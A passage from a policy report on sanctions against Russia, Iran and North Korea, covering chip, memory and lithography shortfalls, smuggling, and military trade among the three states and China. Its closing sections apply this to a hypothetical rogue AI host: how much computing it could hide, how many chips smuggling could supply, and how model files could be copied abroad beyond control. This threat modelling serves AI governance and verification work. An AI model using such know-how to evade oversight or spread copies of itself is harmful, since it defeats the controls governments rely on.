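The ships also need yards big enough to repair them, and Sovcomflot sends them to yards in friendly countries. In August 2026 the first new carrier, the Alexey Kosygin, spent nearly two weeks circling off China's east coast after unloading, possibly waiting for repairs (Humpert, 2026, *Russian Arctic LNG Carrier ‘Alexey Kosygin’ May Be Awaiting Repairs*).

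### What makes a good deniable

A handful of companies, nearly all in countries that apply the sanctions, make the goods that Russia has failed to get. These goods are usually large, and the maker can identify each one by its serial number. They also need the maker's help for years after the sale. The table includes aircraft parts, which Russia still gets, for comparison.

| Goods | Makers | Second-hand market | Maker's later help | Outcome for Russia |
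|---|---|---|---|---|
| New airliners | Airbus and Boeing | None | Essential | Denied |
| Largest gas turbines | Three dominate | Small | Essential | Denied so far |
| Icebreaking gas carriers | Very few yards, Western tank membranes | Very small | Mainly repairs | Two so far, years late |
| Contract production of advanced chips | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan | None | Needed for every order | TSMC stopped in 2022 |
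| Newest chip-printing machines | ASML in the Netherlands | Older models only | Essential | Denied, but old machines reportedly arrive |
| Aircraft parts | Many | Large | Varies | Arrive through middlemen |

The Finnish broadcaster Yle found about 4,000 shipments of Airbus and Boeing parts to Russia between February 2022 and September 2024, involving more than 360 companies. The shipments ranged from electronics to engines, and about a third came from the United Arab Emirates, according to Air Data News. Summaries of the investigation differ on the total value, with Air Data News giving up to €1 billion and The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025) giving at least €1 billion.

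Many aircraft parts have serial numbers and come from well-known manufacturers, so those features alone don't make it possible to deny a product through sanctions. A new airliner has only one possible seller, but airlines, repair shops and scrapyards all over the world own aircraft parts and can sell them without asking the manufacturer.

Iran has obtained whole airliners in the same way, by buying them used. Five Boeing 777s once flown by Singapore Airlines and its subsidiary Scoot moved to Lanzhou, China, by March 2024, then through Jakarta and Siem Reap, Cambodia. They reached Iran on 15 July 2025, according to Middle East Forum's *Iran's Mahan Air Defies Sanctions, Acquires U.S.-Built Boeing 777s*. They travelled under temporary registrations from Madagascar, whose regulator said someone had altered the certificates' expiry date, ch-aviation reported. Iran's aviation authority called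 the purchase legal but said it had used "our unique ways".

The size of a 777 made the purchase easy to notice, and satellite images confirmed the jets' arrival, but nobody stopped it in time. Mahan Air, Iran's second-largest airline, began flying them on 14 December 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Iran executes major sanctions bypass with five Boeing 777s* (2025). How long they keep flying depends largely on their Rolls-Royce engines. Iran may be able to find used parts for the engines, as Russia does for its own fleet, but it can't send them to Rolls-Royce for overhaul.

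Whether a product arrives at all therefore seems to depend on how many independent sellers it has, while how long it works depends on how much it relies on its maker. Size and serial numbers help outsiders trace a product, but tracing prevents a sale only if the seller can still refuse or a government on the route will seize the product. AI accelerators have few makers, like airliners, but many companies own and can resell them, like aircraft parts.

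### How a factory makes a chip

A country that can't import enough chips might try to make its own. A factory makes chips on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit. The light changes the film where it lands, which lets the factory wash away part of the film in that pattern. The factory then etches the exposed surface, adds material to it or changes its electrical properties. It removes the rest of the film and starts on the next layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, and each has to line up with those below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

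The printing step is called lithography. It limits how small the circuit can be, because light blurs when the pattern is too fine:

smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on how well the factory controls the process. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, so with k at 0.28 they can print features of about 40 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a smaller aperture of 0.33, but their 13.5-nanometre light lets them print features of about 13 nanometres with k at 0.32.

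Factories with only deep-ultraviolet machines can print finer patterns by exposing one layer several times, but each extra exposure costs money and can introduce errors. Modern process names, such as "5 nm", no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature.

Only ASML sells EUV machines. A laser produces their light by hitting tens of thousands of tiny droplets of molten tin every second, and their mirrors have to be smooth almost to the atom. ASML and its specialised suppliers took decades to develop the machines. A newcomer needs equivalents of those suppliers, as well as the pure chemicals, masks and measuring tools that the rest of the factory requires.

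### What Russia can make

Russian companies can design fairly advanced processors, but MCST, which designs the Elbrus processors, and Baikal Electronics relied on TSMC to make their best chips. TSMC stopped supplying Russia in 2022, when Taiwan joined the export controls after the invasion of Ukraine. The newest Elbrus and Baikal designs needed a 16 nm process, which no Russian factory had.

A chip order is hard to disguise completely because the factory receives the design, but a front company can hide who will use the chip. In 2024 TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese company, after a chip like the one it had made for Sophgo was found in an accelerator from Huawei, which had been unable to order from TSMC openly since 2020. Sanctions can therefore block access to contract production only if the factory checks its customers carefully.

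Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, uses foreign equipment to make chips in volume with features down to about 90 nanometres. That is good enough for bank cards, many simple controllers and probably some weapons, but far too coarse for AI accelerators. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors on a chip of 814 square millimetres. Intel's 90-nanometre Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million on 112 square millimetres. At that density, an H100 would need about 72,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than two of the 200-millimetre wafers that Russia uses. It would also be far slower and use far more electricity.

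Russia's lithography programme is at an even earlier stage. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), near Moscow, developed a 350-nanometre machine with the Belarusian company Planar. heise online's *Chip production* describes this as 1990s technology. The machine can expose an area of 22 by 22 millimetres (484 square millimetres) at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*. An H100 design wouldn't fit in that area, even if the machine could print features small enough.

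| Goal | Earlier promise | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm machine | First example in 2024 | On sale in April 2026 |
| 130 nm machine | Ready by 2026 | Production planned from 2027 |
| Karat analogue chip factory, Yekaterinburg | Open by the end of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| 28 nm chips made in Russia | | Factories in 2028–2030, first chips by 2031 |
| EUV machines | | Three stages, to 2037 |

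The 130-nanometre machine may be less late than it looks. In September 2024 Russia's industry minister said it would be ready by 2026 (www1.ru, 2024). *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that ZNTC plans to start producing it in 2027. Russia could meet both dates if it finishes a prototype this year. The bigger problem is that 130 nanometres is coarser than what Mikron already makes with foreign equipment. The machine could help Russia keep making simple chips when old foreign machines wear out, but it would not let Russia make finer chips than it does now.

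The Karat factory was supposed to supply all the analogue chips that Russia needs. Analogue chips handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage and can be made with old processes, so this should be one of the easier goals. The factory's launch was delayed to 2027 because a design bureau was not ready, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Delays Launch of Yekaterinburg Microchip Plant to 2027* (2026), so sanctions may have had little to do with the delay.

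Notebookcheck reported that MCST's deputy director expects the first 28 nm factories between 2028 and 2030. TSMC was already making 28 nm chips in 2011. ZNTC's machines couldn't print chips that fine, so the factories would almost certainly need foreign machines. Russian companies have reportedly imported obsolete ASML machines from China, so there is again a second-hand market. But a working factory needs many machines that work together, plus engineers who can keep them running without ASML.

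Lee and Kuo report in *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development* that an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences published a separate, long-term plan in 2025 for EUV machines with a wavelength of 11.2 nanometres. With equally good optics, these machines could print features 17% smaller than ASML's wavelength allows. They would use xenon instead of tin, which should leave less debris on the optics.

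The first machine, due between 2026 and 2028, would make 40 nm chips and expose at most 3 by 3 millimetres at a time, according to 3DTested's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. A chip the size of an H100 would need about 90 exposures per layer, so the machine looks more suitable for research than for mass production. The physics is sound, but the roadmap is weak evidence that Russia will have usable machines in the 2030s, because much easier projects have run late.

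Iran is probably further behind than Russia, although little reliable information about its chip industry is public. Its universities and companies can design chips, but it has no known factory that makes modern processors in volume and no known lithography programme on the scale of ZNTC's. Its drones depend on foreign electronics, which also suggests that it can't make what it needs at home.

### Memory, the other bottleneck

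Even a country with an excellent chip factory couldn't make a modern accelerator without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips, joined by thousands of vertical connections, that sits beside the processor and feeds it data very quickly.

The speed matters because an AI model reads most of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory for each piece of text it produces. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its HBM, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second. With ordinary server memory that delivers 300 gigabytes a second, it could do so only about four times. When a model serves many users at once, each reading can produce text for several of them, but slow memory still leaves much of the processor idle.

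SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. Russia and Iran are not known to make any. To make an accelerator like the H100, they would have to learn to make both the processor and the memory, which are among the hardest products in the world to manufacture, and then join them in one package.

### China as a supplier

China is the only country outside the sanctions coalition that makes advanced accelerators in large numbers, and its leading producer, Huawei, has trouble supplying even China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects this to fall to 11 times as much by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times, because Huawei is stuck on 5–7 nm-class processes.

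Multiplying the two gaps suggests that Nvidia's total output would be roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, likewise argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. The Council wants to keep export controls on China, so it has a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but its figure fits Epoch AI's. In November 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

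The Council expects China's shortage of AI chips to get worse, so Huawei can sell almost all its output within China. That makes very large exports to Russia or Iran unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller ones. Ten thousand accelerators would be less than 1% of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China, and the Chinese government could probably spare that many for a partner.

Chinese accelerators would also be harder to use at first, because most AI software was written for Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek has some of China's best AI engineers and is close to the manufacturer, advantages that a Russian or Iranian team would lack.

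Good evidence that Chinese accelerators reach Russia or Iran in quantity is hard to find. Ahmed (2026), in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*, argues that export controls are creating the conditions for a chip trade between China and Russia, but this is a forecast rather than a record of deliveries. The Chinese resellers who advertise to Russian buyers on Telegram have been offering smuggled Nvidia chips. Russians may prefer Nvidia, or investigators may have found these offers because they were searching for Nvidia's name.

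American pressure would probably do little to stop Huawei from selling to Russia, because Huawei has been under American export restrictions since 2019 and has already lost most of its American business. A Chinese bank, by contrast, could still lose its access to dollars. For now, the main obstacles to Huawei's sales are the shortage in China and the Chinese government's own priorities. The shortage should ease as memory production grows, and Russia's supply would then depend mostly on a political decision in Beijing.

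## What Russia, Iran and North Korea supply to each other, and what China supplies

Russia, Iran and North Korea also supply each other. A seller already under heavy sanctions has little to fear from new ones, and Russia can send goods to both partners without using a third country's ports. Russia has been at the centre of this trade since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because the war uses up huge numbers of drones, shells and missiles. Evidence of recent trade between Iran and North Korea is hard to find.

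| From | To | Goods or people | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Russia | Shells and rockets | 4 million to 9 million, over different periods |
| North Korea | Russia | Ballistic missiles | 148 by the start of 2025 |
| North Korea | Russia | Troops | About 14,000 by March 2025 |
| Russia | North Korea | Air defence | At least one Pantsir vehicle |
| Russia | North Korea | Refined fuel | More than a million barrels in 2024 |
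| Iran | Russia | Shahed drones | Hundreds, then the technology to make them |
| Russia | Iran | Explosives, ammunition, drone parts | Unknown |
| Russia | Iran | Helicopter missile launchers | 90 agreed, delivery unproven |

### North Korean shells, missiles and troops

North Korea began sending Russia ammunition in September 2023, at first by rail and later mostly by ship, according to the MSMT. By March 2025, four Russian-flagged cargo ships had carried nearly 16,000 containers of ammunition from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia in 64 voyages. The shipping figures come from a Reuters and Open Source Centre analysis cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about North Korean forces joining Russia's war against Ukraine* (2026).

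Estimates of what the containers held vary widely. One MSMT member estimates up to 9 million rounds in 2024 alone, while the Open Source Centre estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The Open Source Centre's figures imply about 260 to 360 rounds per container. If the ships in the higher estimate carried as many containers each, every container would have held more than 700 rounds. That is plausible for small ammunition but not for 152-millimetre shells, which weigh over 40 kilograms each. The 9 million therefore probably includes many smaller rounds, and the two estimates may conflict less than they seem to.

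North Korea also sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, by the MSMT's count. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the total at 148 by the start of 2025. At least some were newly made. On parts of one missile, Conflict Armament Research found the number 113, which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar.

More than 11,000 North Korean soldiers went to Russia in late 2024, and over 3,000 more followed by March 2025. In April 2025, Russia and North Korea confirmed that North Korean troops had fought Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. That June, a senior Russian official announced that North Korea would send 1,000 mine-clearing troops and 5,000 military construction workers to the same region.

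North Korea may no longer be sending Russia shells and missiles. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in November 2026 that North Korea had paused deliveries in October, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia* (2026). It reportedly did so because a Russian deputy foreign minister had said Moscow would help ease tensions between the two Koreas. North Korea was also said to be holding off on a Russian request to increase its force in Russia from about 8,500 to 50,000.

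Reuters could not verify the claim, and Ukraine benefits if its enemies look divided. Meduza's *Ukrainian intelligence says North Korea has stopped sending troops and missiles* (2026) reports that official sources in Russia and North Korea mention no dispute and that delegations were still travelling between the two capitals. But if the claim is right, one diplomatic remark was enough to interrupt a major source of Russia's ammunition.

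### What Russia gives in return

Less is known about what Russia pays, and the MSMT gives no total price. It found that North Korea can make payments through ruble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a Russian-backed region of Georgia. Rubles are hard to spend outside Russia, so North Korea has good reason to take payment in fuel, food or equipment. Reliable figures on food shipments are hard to find.

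The military help is better documented. Russia has sent North Korea at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and drones, along with jamming equipment and advice on how to use it. In October 2026 the EU sanctioned Russian organisations that it accuses of contributing to North Korea's weapons of mass destruction (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*).

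Russia also gives North Korea data on how North Korean missiles perform in Ukraine, and the MSMT thinks this has improved their guidance. Navies cannot intercept this data as they can cargo, and North Korea could not easily have bought it elsewhere, since few countries fire ballistic missiles at modern air defences.

### How Russia learned to build the Shahed

Iran started by selling Russia finished drones. From late August 2022 it supplied hundreds of Shahed-131s and Shahed-136s, which fly into their target and explode, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?*

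By November 2022 Iran and Russia had secretly agreed to set up a drone assembly plant at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, Russia. Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* compares the early arrangement to a franchise, in which Iran shipped complete drones in pieces. According to The Moscow Times, Alabuga assembled around 70 in March 2023.

Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* reports that Iran then handed over drawings, software and production technology, and Russia moved towards making the drones itself. Much of the evidence comes from files that hackers stole from Sahara Thunder, an Iranian company that ships oil and buys military goods. C4ADS's *Airborne Axis* (2025) used the files to map a deal worth billions of dollars between Sahara Thunder and Alabuga.

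Russia had launched about 8,060 Shahed drones by September 2024, or roughly 11 a day over two years. By February 2026 it was making hundreds a day, according to DroneXL's *Iran's drone blueprint gave Russia a mass-production weapon* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the former CIA official Amy McAuliffe. Russia went from importing the drone to mass-producing it in about three and a half years. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that Russia has begun sending drones back to Iran.

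Russia still relies on Western and Chinese suppliers for many of the parts, including the engine, fuel pump, navigation system, semiconductors and antenna components, according to McAuliffe's article, reprinted by The African Mirror as *Russia’s drone pipeline*. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concludes that Russia could not keep up its drone output without Chinese components, according to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*.

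Iran couldn't end Russia's dependence on foreign parts because it depends on them too. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, reports that 80% of the components in Iran's own Shahed drones are American. Iran gave Russia a proven design and a way to build it, but each drone still needed foreign parts.

### Goods that none of them makes

Sanctioned states can get goods from each other that at least one of them makes. North Korea makes artillery shells, Iran had a cheap long-range drone, and Russia has oil and air-defence systems. None of the three makes advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory or the machines that print such chips, so they can supply these to each other only by reselling imports.

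Suppose Russia, Iran and North Korea have each smuggled in 1,000 accelerators. Pooling them would not increase the total of 3,000. One country could use all 3,000 to train a larger model, but the other two would then have none. An alliance with a fourth state that also had to smuggle its chips would have the same limitation.

The partners can still help each other find sellers. According to McAuliffe, Iran has used its network of brokers to get Western components for Russia, and set up new companies after the US Treasury sanctioned the old ones. An expert told DW that Iran had also advised Russia on evading sanctions. This help may make smuggling faster, but it doesn't create more chips, and the partners can end up competing for the same ones. Russia and Iran sometimes use the same illicit procurement networks, according to Nicole Grajewski's analysis for Russia Matters, *In Iran’s War, Russia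 Serves as Backstage Partner* (2026).

Even a partner that makes a product may have none to spare. North Korea could send millions of shells because it wasn't fighting a war of its own. Russia makes the air-defence missiles that Iran needs, but it has been using them up in Ukraine.

### China as supplier and customer

China can supply far more of what Russia, Iran and North Korea lack than they can supply to each other, and it buys much of what they sell. China was the main buyer of Iran's oil before the 2026 war, and South Korea's spy agency considers it North Korea's main source of oil. It also supplies most of Russia's export-controlled components and machine tools.

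China accounts for about 40% of Russia's goods trade, up from 18% in 2019, according to Deryugina and Shepotylo. China supplied about 58% of Russia's imports in the first four months of 2026. In the year to April, Russia bought about two and a half times as much from China as from its next nine suppliers combined. Russia accounts for only 3.6% of China's goods trade.

China uses this advantage to get cheaper oil. Before the invasion it paid about the same for Russian crude as for other crude, but since 2022 it has paid roughly 5–9% less, and at times in 2026 about 13% less. A 10% discount costs the Russian treasury about $3 billion a year, or 3% of its oil and gas revenue. This is a serious cost but one Russia can afford, like the high prices it pays for Chinese machine tools.

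China sells parts and machines that Russian factories use to make weapons, but Deryugina and Shepotylo point out that it has avoided openly transferring arms to Russia. This lets China profit from the war while keeping some distance from it.

### The case for pressure on China

Deryugina and Shepotylo want the EU to use its trade with China to end China's military-relevant support for Russia. The EU bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, about five times what Russia now buys from China in a year. The EU would offer China better access to European markets in stages, in return for a verifiable end to that support, and would impose penalties if it continued. A permanent EU unit would track Chinese exports to Russia and to transshipment hubs, and its findings would trigger each stage.

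China would lose little trade by meeting the demand. In early 2025, high-priority goods made up only about 3% of its exports to Russia. Chinese exporters also paused briefly in spring 2022, which suggests that a credible threat could work.

However, Beijing may care about more than trade. In 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told the EU's top diplomat that China could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States would then turn its full attention to China (Euromaidan Press, *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production*). Deryugina and Shepotylo think the oil discount points to opportunism. But China could want Russia to survive and still push for the lowest price on its oil, so the discount is weak evidence about what China would do if the EU made it choose.

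China could also retaliate, for example by restricting exports of critical minerals. The two economists accept this risk and recommend that Europe diversify its suppliers, build stockpiles and compensate the member states that suffer most. These preparations would take time, and a threat made before they were complete might not be believable.

They also argue that China doesn't depend on Russia, which seems too strong. Russia supplies about a fifth of China's energy imports, and these would be harder to replace while the war with Iran is disrupting oil exports from the Persian Gulf. The EU's narrower demand wouldn't restrict this trade, but Russia could threaten to interrupt it if China cut off military supplies to Russia.

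Enforcement would be difficult even if Beijing agreed, because many sellers are small, short-lived trading companies. China could probably stop its large manufacturers from making flight computers for Russian drones more easily than it could stop every reseller of microchips.

### Supply without protection in Iran's war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 tested whether Iran's trading partners would also defend it. The strategic partnership treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 didn't commit either country to defend the other. According to Russia Matters, Iran too had avoided such a commitment, because it didn't want to send troops to Ukraine.

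Israel and the United States had already attacked Iran in June 2025. Russia's support then was mainly rhetorical, as CSIS's *The Limits of Russia’s Friendship* describes. In late February 2026, Russia and Iran held joint military drills a week before the new war. When it began, neither Russia nor China showed any willingness to intervene, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Where are Iran’s allies?*

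Russia has helped Iran in less visible ways. It has provided satellite data for Iranian strikes on US forces and parts for drones guided by fibre-optic cable, according to *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (Joja, 2026). Joja argues for more sanctions on Russia, but America's top general has also confirmed that Russia was aiding Iran. *Russia pledges support to Iran amid war with US* (Powers, 2026) reports that President Putin told his Iranian counterpart in September that Russia was supplying "necessary goods".

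Some of these goods cross the Caspian Sea, which Western navies can't enter. *Russie : révélations sur des livraisons militaires à l'Iran via la Caspienne* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that a European government document obtained by NBC News lists TNT, drone parts and ammunition among the cargoes. The route also carries grain and other ordinary goods, and outsiders rarely know what is on a particular ship (Raufoglu, 2026, *Is Putin's 'Caspian Express' A New Lifeline Between Russia And Iran?*). The route isn't completely safe. Israel attacked the Iranian port of Bandar Anzali in March, and Ukraine hit an Iranian commercial ship in July.

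Larger weapons are harder to send. The leaked documents that Sauer (2026) reported on in *Russia agreed to supply Iran with 90 helicopter missile launchers* describe one such deal but don't prove that Iran received the launchers. Grajewski argues that Russia has no weapons to spare and that Iran would need months to put a major system into use, because it would also need trained operators, software and spare parts.

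China has been even more cautious in public. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Iran was expecting the first of 400 Chinese shoulder-fired air-defence systems under a $60 million to $70 million deal arranged through a Hong Kong company, according to Lrytas' *Kinija neigia ketinanti tiekti ginklų Iranui* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the report had no factual basis, according to Xinhua's *China refutes groundless report on missile supply to Iran* (2026). Even if the report was right, the deal was a sale through a middleman and did not commit China to defending Iran.

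This support may have helped Iran keep fighting, but it did not stop the American blockade from shutting down Iran's seaborne crude exports. North Korea did send soldiers to fight for Russia, under a 2024 treaty that includes a mutual assistance clause. Nobody has yet tested whether Russia would do the same for North Korea.

Russia's help for Iran could also shrink. *Russia's Partnership With Iran* (Marten and Saivetz, 2026) warns that the two countries have a long history of distrust and that their current cooperation is probably not permanent.

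## How an outlaw AI host would differ from a sanctioned state

Sanctions can help even when some goods get through. Russia still gets bearings for its weapons, but it pays more for them and has less money for other things. With an AI host, the goods that get through could matter much more. If the host ordered 50,000 accelerators and other governments stopped 90% of them, 5,000 would still arrive, and that might be enough to keep a dangerous system running.

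Sanctions also work best on a government that can give in. North Korea could stop testing missiles in return for relief, and other countries could see that it had stopped. An AI host might have no reliable concession to offer, because copies of the system could already be in other countries.

### No great power as a supplier

China buys from or supplies all three sanctioned states, and Russia supplies North Korea with fuel. A host that both China and the United States opposed would have no comparable partner. This is probably the best reason to expect such a host to be easier to isolate than those states, because the lack of a partner would affect its access to almost everything it needs, including chips, transformers and banks willing to handle its payments.

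But the great powers would have to agree to isolate the host and keep to that agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, and it concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Even a consensus that has been reached can break down. Russia let the cap on North Korea's fuel imports pass in 2017, but by 2024 it was loading fuel onto North Korean tankers.

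If one great power thought the system was useful, or not very dangerous, the host would be in much the same position as Iran or North Korea. If a great power were the host, the record of sanctions on weaker states would be of little use in predicting what would happen.

### Few makers, but many resellers

Very few factories make AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only two or three plants probably support the process used to make most AI chips. Governments could put inspectors in these plants and follow each new chip to its buyer, which they could never do for ball bearings.

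Chips that have already left the factory are harder to control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. They added up public allegations of diverted chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. They also multiplied the number of Chinese black-market sellers by their likely sales. The methods gave middle estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

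The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's middle assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. But even the low end of the range is far more than the few thousand chips a small host might want.

This is still weak evidence about what a host could get. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so a smuggler only has to get them across the border and can then advertise them openly. If China joined the coalition against the host, it could close that market.

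### A stock of chips that lasts

Russia uses up microchips whenever it launches a missile, and North Korea burns the fuel it imports. A data centre can use the same chips for years. A host that already had enough chips when the sanctions began could therefore keep operating much longer than a weapons factory could.

Some countries may already have enough chips. ByteDance's planned project in Malaysia alone would contain about 36,000 recent ones. Export controls can stop new purchases, but they don't remove chips that a country has already bought lawfully. Other governments also couldn't reliably switch those chips off remotely. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that chips with dependable built-in controls would take another two to five years to develop.

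The host's ageing hardware would help the coalition, but slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, new chips would be about ten times as energy-efficient as the host's after five years. But old chips keep their value when new ones are hard to get. In China, the price of servers with Nvidia's A100, a five-year-old chip, roughly tripled in 2026 to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware).

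Better software can also make up for old hardware. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. A host with a fixed stock of chips could therefore train better models over time while still falling behind countries that kept buying new chips. Isolation would gradually reduce the danger if the host's system was dangerous because it was better than everyone else's, but not if it was dangerous whatever others had.

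Breakdowns are a more immediate problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 5,000 chips would have about one every ten hours. Technicians can fix many of these faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, so the host would need skilled staff more often than new chips. Faults also disrupt running finished models less than training, because a fault usually stops only the copies on the affected machines.

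### How large a data centre a state could hide

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have estimated how much computing a state could hide. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, "if they have the chips to begin with". Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide. The table also includes estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten, who examined how detection gets harder as sites get smaller.

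| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Outward signs | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | Probably not from its appearance |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Unclear |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | Uses as much power as about 5,500 American homes | A state could probably hide it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers beside a small building | Probably, unless the state hides it well |
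| 100,000 | 150 MW | Huge building and power supply | Very likely |

Cooling equipment is the main clue that a building is a data centre. Cooling towers are common on very large buildings, but a row of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres looks odd. A smaller data centre, though, can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket.

The 10-megawatt limit is less certain than it looks because it depends mainly on one test, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This evidence doesn't cover intelligence agencies, which may do much better using informants and intercepted messages. But a state that disguised its buildings could hide more than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

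Hiding such a site underwater would be especially difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that power and cooling for 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would be manageable, but repairs would not, because technicians can't reach a sealed capsule to reconnect a cable. Construction would also require special ships, which outsiders can track. Teague and colleagues think a state would more probably use an underground site or a building disguised as a factory.

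A state could also split a large project. Twenty hidden sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 in total, and Scher and Thiergart expect training one model across such sites to become practical. They suggest that even a 30% increase in cost would not deter a determined state. But twenty sites would need far more staff than one, and any of these people could reveal the project. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

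Secrecy would matter less to an openly defiant host. North Korea doesn't hide the existence of its nuclear programme, and sanctions have not ended it. A hidden site mainly protects the host against sabotage and air strikes.

### What 5,000 chips could run

Measurements of an existing model allow a rough estimate. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) ran one copy of a Chinese model on eight AMD MI250-series processors, an older type of accelerator. The copy handled 64 requests at once and produced 1,327 tokens a second in total. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

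If each copy needs eight chips, then:

5,000 chips ÷ 8 = 625 copies

625 copies × 64 requests = 40,000 requests at once

625 copies × 1,327 tokens = about 830,000 tokens a second

The system would generate about 21 tokens, or roughly 15 words, a second for each request, far faster than a person can type. The host could therefore run 40,000 separate tasks at once from a site that a state could probably hide.

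This estimate could be too low or too high. Newer chips would be much faster, and an MI250 accelerator contains two of the processors that Huang used, so counting whole accelerators would double the result. But the figures cover only writing answers, and a system that had to read long documents first would produce less. A system dangerous enough to unite most governments against it might also be much larger. If each copy needed ten times as many chips, 5,000 chips could run only about 62 copies and 4,000 tasks.

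### Copies outside the host's territory

A sanctioned state has to ship its missiles physically, but an outlaw AI host could send a trained model over the internet because the model is a set of files. A one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. If other governments cut the host's internet links, someone could carry the files out on a hard drive.

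This makes a host harder to isolate and makes isolating it less useful. Huang's copy ran on a single machine, so a group abroad with one such machine could run a similar system. One machine is much harder to find than a data centre. Governments would have to search for copies in their own countries as well as put pressure on the host.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's files in a few heavily guarded data centres so that inspectors can monitor all its uses. They warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. It would have to be in place before the host got the files. After that, controlling chips would limit how many copies could run, but probably couldn't stop them all.

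### Whether money or chips would run out first

The $6.3 billion Binance theft shows how much a state with little lawful trade can steal at once. A host with that much money could spend it on Nvidia's B300 chips at four times the American price, the same 300% premium that Russia seems to pay for critical Chinese goods.

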